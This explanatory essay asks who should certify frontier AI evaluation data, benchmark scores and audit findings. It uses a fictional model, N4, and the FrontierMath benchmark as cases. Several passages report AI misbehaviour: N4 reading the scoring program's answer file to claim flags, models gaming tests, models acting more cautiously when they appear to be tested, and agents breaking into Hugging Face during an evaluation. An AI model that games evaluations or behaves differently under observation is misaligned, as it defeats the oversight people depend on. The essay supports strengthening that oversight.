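# Who should certify evaluation data and audit results for frontier AI systems

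## What is there to certify, and who does it today?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, with the software built around them. A small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and are responsible for them. Before releasing a model, a developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The developer then reports the main results in a "system card", a document published with the model. It uses some of these results to advertise the product and others to support safety claims, such as the claim that the model gives little help to someone trying to break into a computer network.

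Outsiders can seldom check such claims because they usually lack the tasks, the exact version of the model and the records of the test runs. Other industries handle this problem through certification, in which a body formally states that data, a result or a system meets a stated standard. For example, a laboratory puts its mark on an electrical appliance, and an auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) finds that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

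### Data, scores and findings

A certificate could attach to the evaluation data, to the score that a model obtained with it, or to the findings of an audit.

Evaluation data means the tasks, answer keys, scoring code and records of each run. A certificate would state that the tasks measure what their writers claim, that the keys are correct, that the records are complete and that the tasks stayed out of the models' training material. A certifier would have to check the run records and training material separately for each model. The tasks and keys are the same for every model, so several developers could rely on one certificate for those.

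A certificate for a score is narrower. It would state that a named version of a model got a given result on those tasks, under a given scoring rule and harness (the software, tools and budget the tester gives the model). Someone with the same materials could repeat the test to check the result.

An audit is an outside examination of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. It can address questions that a benchmark score does not answer. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, lists several: whether the system's controls perform as the company claims, whether the test data has adequate provenance, and whether someone inside the company with real power, and no part in building the system, reviews it.

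A developer can honestly report a score on a benchmark whose answer key is full of errors. It can also report a correct score on excellent data and then break its own policy by releasing the model.

### An invented claim, from task to release

To illustrate some real difficulties, suppose a fictional developer, Northfield, wants to release a model called N4. Under Northfield's published policy, a model that completes more than 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks can be released only to vetted customers. N4's system card reports 14 percent, so Northfield releases it to everybody.

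Northfield's 200 tasks are all "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, on a target computer. Readers of the system card have to trust that these exercises stand in for real attacks. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government body that tests frontier models (the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI), reports that performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low result in one area does not settle how much help a model would give in another. Readers also have to trust that the answer keys are right and that the model's training data did not include the test tasks or their answers, a problem called contamination. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on the tasks outsiders bring.

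Another thing to certify is whether the N4 that Northfield tested was the same N4 that customers receive. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have given outside evaluators weaker or compressed versions without notice when servers were overloaded, and that updates in the middle of an evaluation have invalidated earlier results.

The harness can change the result even more. N4 may find few flags with one attempt and no tools, and a lot more with good software, many attempts and a large budget. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's full ability "elicitation". The AI Security Institute concedes that it has a long way to go before it could claim to match the most that a well-motivated attacker might achieve. The 14 percent is therefore closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of the worst case. A developer gains from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so it has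 less reason to try hard than on a coding benchmark, where it gains from a high one. Readers must trust that Northfield's staff worked to raise a number that their employer would like to keep down.

Scoring requires judgment, even though a script can compare flags. Suppose N4 found 28 flags by breaking into the target and another 16 by reading a file where the scoring program kept the answers. If Northfield counts those 16 as failures, N4 solved 28 of 200 tasks, or 14 percent. If it counts them as successes, N4 solved 44, or 22 percent, and under the policy it should go only to vetted customers. If Northfield drops the 16 tasks, the result is 28 of 184, or 15.2 percent. One can defend any of these choices, even counting the 16 as successes, since reading a file that nobody meant the model to see is a kind of hacking. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's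 GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the standard error of Northfield's figure is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 19 percent. That interval accounts for chance in which tasks were drawn, but not for a weak harness, a wrong model version or the treatment of the 16 flags. The treatment of the flags alone is enough to move the result over the threshold.

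Northfield also decides which runs appear in the system card and how much of the method to describe. Developers sometimes have similar control over what outside testers publish. METR disclosed at the start of its GPT-5.6 Sol report that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text.

At the release decision, readers have to trust that the 20 percent threshold is meaningful, that nobody moved it after seeing the result, and that management obeyed it. The AI Security Institute has a longer-term ambition to fix in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. Even an honest test with a fixed threshold may be a poor guide to what happens after release. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that present techniques often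 fail to predict real-world performance. One possible reason is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the research nonprofit Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who appeared to be asking. A model's answers tended to be more cautious when the person appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average.

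A certificate for Northfield's data would settle doubts about the tasks, answer keys and contamination. A certificate for the score would settle doubts about the model version, harness and scoring rule, at least to the extent of disclosing the tester's choices. Only an audit would cover how results were selected and the decision to release.

Outsiders could check the 14 percent in two ways, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes as confirmation and robustness work. In confirmation, outsiders examine how the developer ran its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow. In robustness work, they test the same safety claim with their own methods. Confirmation would catch the 16 flags, but it might well miss a kind of attack that Northfield never thought to include.

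How firm a certificate can be depends on the kind of claim it covers. ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the general vocabulary for testing and certification, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true. Validation confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible. "N4 scored 14 percent" can be verified, while "N4 is safe to release" can only be validated. Before February 2025, the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification, meaning certification that a system is safe. That doubt still has force, but it is a much weaker objection to vouching for a set of tasks or a number.

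### Who does what in a certification scheme

Northfield wrote the rule, ran the test and announced the result. A full certification scheme has four roles. The first is to set the standard, by writing down the requirements and the method for checking them. ISO/IEC call whoever develops and maintains these rules the "scheme owner", which can be a government authority, a trade association or a testing body. The second is to test the object by the agreed procedure. The third is to certify, by reviewing the test results, deciding whether they show that the object meets the requirements, and issuing a statement to that effect. The fourth is to accredit the certifier, which means formally demonstrating that it is competent and impartial and works consistently. An accreditation body's authority can come from a government, contracts or market acceptance.

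In Northfield's case, a standard-setter would have set the 20 percent line and decided how to treat stolen flags before anyone ran N4. A laboratory would have run it, a certifier would have checked the records, and an accreditation body could have withdrawn accreditation from a certifier that approved bad records. One organization may hold two of these roles, and testing and certifying are easy to combine. But the answer to who should certify can differ for each role. A US executive order already defines a "covered frontier model" by a classified benchmark of cyber ability, which makes the government a standard-setter. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would give that role to a body that the frontier developers fund. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* reports both the order and his proposal.

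A certificate also needs checking after it is issued. ISO/IEC provide for surveillance, meaning repeated checks to keep a statement valid, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw the statement. Because developers change their models often, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which may happen within days.

The ISO/IEC definitions also classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the object assessed. First-party assessment is done by the organization that provides the object, as when Northfield tests N4. It remains first-party if Northfield brings in a consultant and controls the consultant's work. Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a bank that tries out N4 before buying it. Third-party assessment is done by a person or organization that is independent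 of the provider and has no user interest in the object. Under these definitions, only a third party can certify. A provider's own statement is a "declaration", which is the right name for most of what a system card contains.

Papers on AI use these terms differently. Suppose Northfield pays a firm to examine N4 and lets it work as it sees fit. The firm can be a third party under the ISO/IEC definition, and also in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which uses the term for ostensibly independent bodies engaged specifically for an audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would classify it as a second party because of its contract with Northfield. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would classify it as an "external" auditor, and reserves "third party" for those the developer did not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist. ISO/IEC, however, list regulators who protect consumers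 among their examples of second parties. So when a company announces a "third-party assessment", readers can tell very little from the phrase alone about who hired whom. The ISO/IEC definition has the advantage of being based on control while leaving open whether payment amounts to control.

### The position in late 2026

Developers still produce most of the evidence about their own models. Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that companies have largely been responsible for evaluating their own technology. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in saying this, but evaluators have told reporters something similar. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that transparency was "quite poor overall".

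Outside testing exists on a small scale. In the same report, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, estimated that the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide. The private evaluators of frontier models include METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and each tends to specialize in particular risks. The government evaluators are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Most of this testing happens by agreement with the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's arrangements with the two government bodies as voluntary. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's model evaluations. Of the six latest, from April 2025 to September 2026, five were partnerships with the developer, and the other covered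 the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

Some testers assess models without being invited. Gray Swan, a private company, publishes a tracker that compares many developers' models on 17 indicators, and says it pays for these public assessments itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the rate at which models gamed their tests ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Scores from outside the developers are an improvement on a declaration, but nobody certifies Gray Swan's figures either.

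Outside assessment grew quickly after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. On September 29 six companies signed a White House accord in which they promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside the company. In November OpenAI named four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyze models while they train. The terms differ between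 assessors, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI keeps a say over much of what they may see and whom they may talk to.

These arrangements may well produce useful findings, but they fall short of certification because there is no agreed standard to certify against. In September 2026, Krywko found no such standard for a rigorous AI audit, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described the same gap a month later. Desai points out that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for their work. Under it, SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, while AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation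 often needs at least 20. The disclosure helps readers judge how much weight to give the result, but there was no certifier to refuse a certificate.

The closest existing certification, AIUC-1, covers AI agents rather than evaluation data or audit results, and includes retesting every quarter. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, now offers it together with its established examinations of companies' security controls. Brundage and colleagues wrote at the start of 2026 that frontier AI auditing, which they define as requiring deep access to developers' non-public information, "does not yet exist". As far as the public record shows, no body certifies evaluation data, scores or audit findings across the industry, and no recognized body accredits frontier AI auditors.

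Four kinds of organization could do this work. Governments could certify through public institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI, which already test models. Public statistical agencies, which compile official figures such as inflation and unemployment, could vouch for evaluation data as they do for economic data. Independent auditors, whether nonprofits or members of an audit profession, could examine developers against stated criteria and publish their findings. Private firms could test and certify as a business. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* outlines one family of such proposals, in which the state would set safety outcomes and license competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) to certify that developers meet them.

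## What makes a certifier impartial and legitimate?

A government institute, a statistical agency, an auditor and a private testing firm would each be tempted to go wrong in a different way, so it helps to set the criteria before assessing any of them. A certifier is impartial if it has nothing to gain from a particular result, and competent if it can tell a true claim from a false one. Impartiality and competence determine how far anyone should believe the certificate. Legitimacy is separate from both, and a certifier has it if the people affected by its decisions, including those who dislike a particular result, have good reason to accept its right to decide.

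### Impartiality

Most obviously, the certifier must have no financial stake in the developer. An evaluator who owns Northfield shares, for example, loses money if N4 fails. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and holdings, so that outsiders can check for such stakes. Many frontier developers are private companies, and the public cannot look up their shareholders, so an accreditation body would have to compare the register with the developers' own records.

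A certifier's pay must not depend on the result. A bonus for a pass is easy to find in a contract and easy to ban. A flat fee leaves much of the problem, because the auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on favorable findings. Other professions therefore look at the share of a firm's income that comes from one client, which can be calculated from its accounts. They typically consider independence in doubt when that share reaches 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. But frontier AI has few developers. A firm that worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get almost 17 percent of its income from each one. It would need clients in other industries, a higher limit, or a payer other than the developer. Philanthropy is one alternative source of payment, though Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments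 of General Purpose AI* describes it as unpredictable and insufficient.

A certifier also should not review its own work. If a firm advised Northfield on N4's safeguards and then certified them, a bad finding would amount to admitting that its advice was poor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes barring verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The proposal is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US law that stopped accountants from selling certain other services to companies they audit. A list of everything the certifier has sold to the developer would be enough to check compliance. For evaluation data, the rule against self-review means that the people who wrote a set of hacking tasks cannot certify it, even though they may well be the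 best placed to judge it.

Job changes can also create conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hopes to join Northfield next year has a reason to be lenient, and one who left it last year may be judging a friend's work. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period, a minimum gap between working for a developer and auditing it, to apply in both directions. This is one of the easier rules to check, since it can be checked against employment histories. Evaluators who work with one client for a long time can develop the same familiarity without changing jobs, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating them.

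Freedom to publish matters because a developer that controls publication can mislead the public even if every tester is honest. Suppose N4 can solve 22 percent of all relevant tasks, which is over Northfield's threshold of 20 percent, and five laboratories each test it on their own random sample of 200 tasks. The standard error of each result is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 200), or 2.9 percentage points. The lowest of the five results will be, on average, about 1.16 standard errors below the true rate, or 18.6 percent. If Northfield may choose which report to publish, it can expect to have one below the threshold. The remedy is to register each test publicly before it starts, so that people can tell if a report is missing.

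The voluntary AEF-1 standard, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, addresses some threats to impartiality. Payment may not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators control the metrics, how they elicit the property they are testing, and what counts as success. A report that meets the standard names the evaluator and states the scope, the limits on access and any constraints on publication. The weakness is that an evaluator can disclose a constraint and still accept it. METR accepted and disclosed OpenAI's right to approve its GPT-5.6 Sol report, and readers cannot tell what METR would have written without that condition.

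### Competence

An honest certifier can still be wrong, so Kalkar and colleagues propose checking expertise with proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take. If possible, the tests would mix simulated cases into routine work so that evaluators do not know which cases are tests. For AI, a simulated case might be a model deliberately given a known dangerous ability.

A certifier's skill is of limited help if the method is bad, so Kalkar and colleagues want certifiers to say when no validated method exists for a question. They would also approve certifiers only for particular kinds of work, so approval to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not cover assessing cyberattack risks.

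The certifier must also be secure, because it will hold details of N4's safeguards that an attacker would want, and a leak of the test tasks would spoil them for every later model. The body that approves certifiers could check a certifier's security by inspecting its premises, computers and staff.

Without enough access, a certifier can do little more than repeat the developer's account. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the access granted shapes the whole evaluation method. A simple check is to attach to the certificate a list of what the certifier asked for and what the developer refused. Kalkar and colleagues would accept "insufficient evidence" as a proper outcome of an evaluation, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding material.

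### How much access supports which conclusion

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed answer to how much access an auditor needs. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on non-public information, so testing N4 only through its public interface would not count as an audit, however thorough the testing.

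Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an auditor can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the risk. They call these mistakes abstraction errors. For example, Northfield might control the public version of N4 well while its staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions. It might pass an audit in March, then give N4 a new tool in April that the audit didn't cover. N4 might refuse harmful requests in a chat but help with an attack when other software chains many of its steps together. Or the product might be secure while thieves can reach the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, through a neglected research server.

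The number of such errors an auditor can rule out determines the audit's AI Assurance Level (AAL). The costs below are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor may see | Example of a conclusion | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Outputs of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
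| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals of several systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use and release decisions; staff in several departments | The developer's own tests reproduce, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; training data; any process or decision; all relevant staff | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
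| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and short-notice inspections of sites | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

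If these levels are about right, some modest-sounding certificates are hard to give. An auditor could rerun Northfield's hacking tasks at AAL-1, but it would not confirm until AAL-2 that it is testing the same version of N4 that customers get. Certifying that the tasks stayed out of N4's training material is harder still, because someone would have to search that material, and an auditor sees only parts of it at AAL-2 and all of it at AAL-3. Northfield could perhaps let an auditor search the material only for the 200 tasks. This would be much cheaper than a full AAL-3 audit, but the auditor would have to trust that Northfield had handed over all the data.

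The independence rules tighten as the levels rise. AAL-1 needs only standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. AAL-2 adds accreditation, cooling-off periods and a varied client base. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. AAL-4 calls for several audit teams, selected independently of each other. This is a sensible way to match the burden to the stakes, but it leaves the lightest rules at AAL-1, where the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, so a lenient auditor would be hard to catch.

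Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. By the scheme's own standards, someone else should therefore write the final rules, though the authors' affiliations are not an argument against the scheme itself.

### What a certificate must disclose

Readers can apply these criteria only if the certificate includes the relevant facts. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 earlier works on evaluation and proposes a template for this disclosure. The six headings are who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the process kept its integrity, and who reviewed the work. The integrity heading covers how the auditors were chosen and who paid them. Auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations under every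 heading.

They then scored 20 published evaluation reports on frontier systems, dated October 2023 to February 2025. Each report got 2 points per heading for full information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. Scope averaged 1.25 and method 1.15. Access averaged 0.35, with minimal information in seven reports and none in the other thirteen. Integrity averaged 0.15, because only three reports included anything about selection or payment. Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, but only three gave the auditors' background.

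Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research and government AI institutes, and all seven scored zero on integrity. The low integrity score therefore can't be attributed only to developers' own reports, where nobody outside was chosen or paid. The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the testing was. A report that said it had no outside review, and explained why, would get full marks for integrity. The sample also predates the recent growth in outside assessment.

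A certificate for N4's score would therefore have to name the laboratory, who paid it and who chose it. It would also identify the exact version of N4, the harness and the treatment of the 16 disputed flags, and state what Northfield refused to show. Kalkar and colleagues would add the permitted uses, the excluded parts and a rule that the finding does not apply to other versions or settings. Staufer and colleagues also want criteria for when the result becomes obsolete, such as after substantial further training.

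Some information about an evaluation should not be made public. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for openness about an evaluation's intent and the use it is meant to represent. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the paper would withhold dangerous datasets and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards, because publishing them would invite misuse and contamination. These risks do not justify hiding who paid for the evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the developer and the oversight body, and publish a statement of the result, its boundaries and its limitations.

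### Access and expertise against independence

A certifier could fail the criteria for impartiality because of how it met the criteria for competence. The table of assurance levels shows that a firmer conclusion requires more access. Today the developer decides who gets that access, so an auditor who has spent a year inside Northfield has more to lose from a dispute with the developer than one who uses the public product.

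A certifier's independence depends heavily on what the developer controls. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists possible security terms, including company-managed devices, escorted access, activity logs and limits on taking copies off site. These protect secrets, and an evaluator can work under them and still reach an unwelcome conclusion. Control over the evaluator's notes and records is more dangerous, and the paper warns that too much of it could damage the assessment's independence or credibility. If the developer can read the notes during the test, it can prepare its defense or patch the one weakness the evaluator has found. The power to end access is more harmful still, because the evaluator has to write the report knowing that the developer could use it. Kalkar and colleagues would remove that power and let an arbitration authority make binding decisions in disputes over what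 the certifier may see. Accountants who audit companies see highly confidential figures and still form their own opinion, so deep access is compatible with independence, but the two conflict when access depends on the developer's goodwill.

Expertise is harder to secure, because an arbitrator cannot supply experts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that only a handful of well-resourced organizations can conduct rigorous external evaluations. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, and many hold equity in that developer, which they cannot always sell at short notice because many developers are private.

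Kalkar and colleagues would recuse anyone who holds direct equity in the evaluated company or whose immediate family does. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all such people could leave too few auditors. They would bar only the lead auditor from holding direct equity and let others take part if they disclose their holdings. A recent employee of the developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. Brundage and colleagues admit that a lead auditor without conflicts of interest might then lead in name only while a conflicted subcontractor does the real work, and they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

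The more permissive rule seems acceptable for work that somebody else can repeat. If a shareholder runs N4 on the 200 tasks and keeps complete records, a colleague without shares can rerun a sample and catch a false count. Deciding whether the 16 flags count as successes takes judgment, which a rerun can't check, so shareholders should have no part in such decisions or in wording the conclusion. This division makes the shortage of experts easier to manage, since a team needs fewer people to judge than to test. Brundage and colleagues also see a large reserve of technical skill among academic researchers.

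Evaluators who sell their shares in a developer can still have social ties to it. Kalkar and colleagues cite interviews and analysis by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. The two groups share friends and professional networks, and often agree on which risks matter. An evaluator from that circle may test N4's hacking ability carefully but never think to ask how N4 affects the people whose job applications it screens. No register would reveal this, but recruiting from other fields would help, as would writing down the questions before the test and letting outsiders comment on them.

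### Legitimacy

Whoever chooses the written questions needs the authority to do so. Northfield's 20 percent line is a decision about how much risk other people should bear, and technical skill doesn't give anyone the right to make that decision for them. A public mandate prevents a private group from setting such a line on its own authority. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which systems need verification and by what criteria, and want the verifier only to apply those criteria. The test for a public mandate is whether a law or charter names the body that gave the certifier its authority and can revoke it.

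Open procedures guard against criteria bent to suit a client or faction. The certifier should publish its rules before applying them and record who wrote them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes checking who defines the harms, tasks and scoring; who controls the computing power, money and access, and for how long; and whether participants can publish, repeat and continue the evaluation. Applying these checks to Kenya's part in a joint exercise on testing AI agents, the paper finds that Kenya had access through the exercise itself, with no public record of how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. It recommends that each participant lead the work on at least one category of harm.

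A right to challenge findings helps correct mistakes. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a company could dispute a finding before a panel of verifiers who had no part in the original work, and unresolved points would remain visible in the record. But a developer such as Northfield will appeal only against a failure, not a mistaken pass, so customers, rival researchers and people affected by the system also need a way to contest findings. Kalkar and colleagues partly provide for this by letting credible complaints trigger a quality check. Published figures on who appealed and how often the certifier changed its decision would show whether the right works in practice.

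Liability for false assurance makes a careless certificate expensive for the certifier. But Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, which have far less money than developers, may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of ruinous lawsuits, and those are the systems where an outside check is most valuable. They favor legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, provided that it leaves no gap in which neither developer nor auditor is liable. Protecting an auditor from a developer that sues over an honest failing report is easier to defend than protecting it from people harmed by a careless pass. Kalkar and colleagues report that a federal discussion draft of June 2026 would protect licensed verifiers from suits except for willful misconduct. A merely careless verifier would then have little to fear in court. Checking this criterion involves reading the contract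 and the law for such limits, and finding out whether the certifier has the capital or insurance to pay a claim.

An impartial certifier can fail all of these tests. A university team with no ties to any developer might examine N4, decide that 10 percent is the right threshold, and declare N4 unfit for release. Its measurement may be the best available, but Northfield and its customers could still ask who gave the team the right to set the threshold and where they can appeal. Everyone should use the team's measurement as evidence, but no one is obliged to follow its verdict.

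The credit rating agencies before 2008 had the opposite problem. The US government had designated them, and investors relied on their ratings. But the banks whose securities they rated paid them, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities full of risky mortgages received top ratings and then collapsed with the housing market. Official status did not make the ratings accurate, and it probably did harm by giving investors a reason to stop checking for themselves.

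## Who vouches for benchmark data now, and how well does it work?

Benchmark data has no formal certifier, so readers mostly rely on the people who built the benchmark. The builder usually keeps the tasks and corrects the answer keys, and often publishes the scores, which a rule against self-review would forbid. Four well-known benchmarks show how well this works: FrontierMath for mathematics, SWE-bench for programming, ARC-AGI-3 for unfamiliar puzzles, and LMArena, which ranks chatbots by popular vote.

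### What a certificate for test data would cover

A certifier of test data would attest to five properties: correct answer keys, fair scoring, no contamination, secure custody and a stated harness.

An answer key is correct if it gives the right answer to each question as written. The obvious check is to have specialists solve a sample of the tasks without seeing the key, then publish how often they disagreed with it. A programming task has many correct solutions, so to score fairly, the scoring code should accept all of them and reject everything else. Evaluators can check this separately by running the code on solutions that experts already know to be good or bad.

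A certifier that can't search a developer's training data for contamination can still record when the tasks were written, whether they ever appeared on the public web, and whether models can recite the answers.

Secure custody means the certifier knows who has copies of the tasks and keys, and on what terms. This matters even if nobody trains on them, because a developer that holds the tasks can run every experimental version of a model on them and keep whichever changes raise the score. After a few hundred rounds, the score is a less reliable guide to how the model would do on other tasks.

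Finally, a certificate should name the harness, because a score without it can't be compared with anything.

Failures of these properties bias scores in different directions. Wrong answer keys and overly strict scoring make models look weaker than they are, while contamination and lenient scoring make them look stronger. Inflated scores are the concern in a product advertisement. In a test of dangerous abilities, such as Northfield's hacking tasks, scores that are too low are worse because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

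### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems in four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built it and runs models on it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI received the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would get only the statements.

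Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because its contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role without permission. OpenAI gave permission shortly before presenting its o3 model in December. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25 percent, while earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2 percent. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but it did not explain who owned the problems or who had the solutions until January, after one of its contractors complained publicly that the mathematicians had not been told about OpenAI's support. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and blamed the contract. The contract is only a partial excuse, since Epoch AI concedes that it could have told contributors an AI company was the sponsor and often didn't.

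The late disclosure probably harmed trust more than the funding did. Someone had to pay for the problems, and a developer has a legitimate use for a hard test. But mathematicians who might have refused to write problems for OpenAI never got the choice, and readers of the o3 announcement could not take OpenAI's access into account.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders cannot check a verbal promise, and even if OpenAI kept it, the promise as he described it would not stop the company from using the benchmark to choose between experimental models.

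The holdout set was supposed to deal with this. If a model does much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the rest, something is wrong. Besiroglu's apology referred to the holdout set as if it already existed, but Epoch AI described it as still being finalized, so nobody could yet have used it to check o3's 25 percent score.

Later results from the holdout set are reassuring, but they are weak evidence. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI at that point had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to all but 53 of them, which were held out. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI shared neither the problems nor the solutions for the other 20. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the held-out ones.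 In Tier 4 it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55 percent of them and 25 percent of the ones OpenAI had. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points for one run to distinguish it from chance, so a moderate advantage from access could easily go unnoticed. In Tier 4, the two sets of problems may also differ in difficulty. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the held-out problems, solving 10 of 20 against 5 of the 28 that OpenAI can access. Access can hardly have made OpenAI's models worse, so the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage OpenAI has on the others.

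Results from other companies' models would help here, since only OpenAI has access to the problems that aren't held out. If Anthropic's Claude also did 30 points better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, that would suggest those problems are about that much easier. If Claude did 50 points better on them, OpenAI's models would be doing suspiciously well on the problems OpenAI had seen. A certifier should publish this comparison routinely and assign problems to the holdout set at random, so that the two sets start out equally hard.

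The holdout set can't reveal errors in the answer keys, because everyone is scored against the same keys. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42 percent. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of the problems, but the errors remained for 19 months in one of the most cited tests of mathematical ability.

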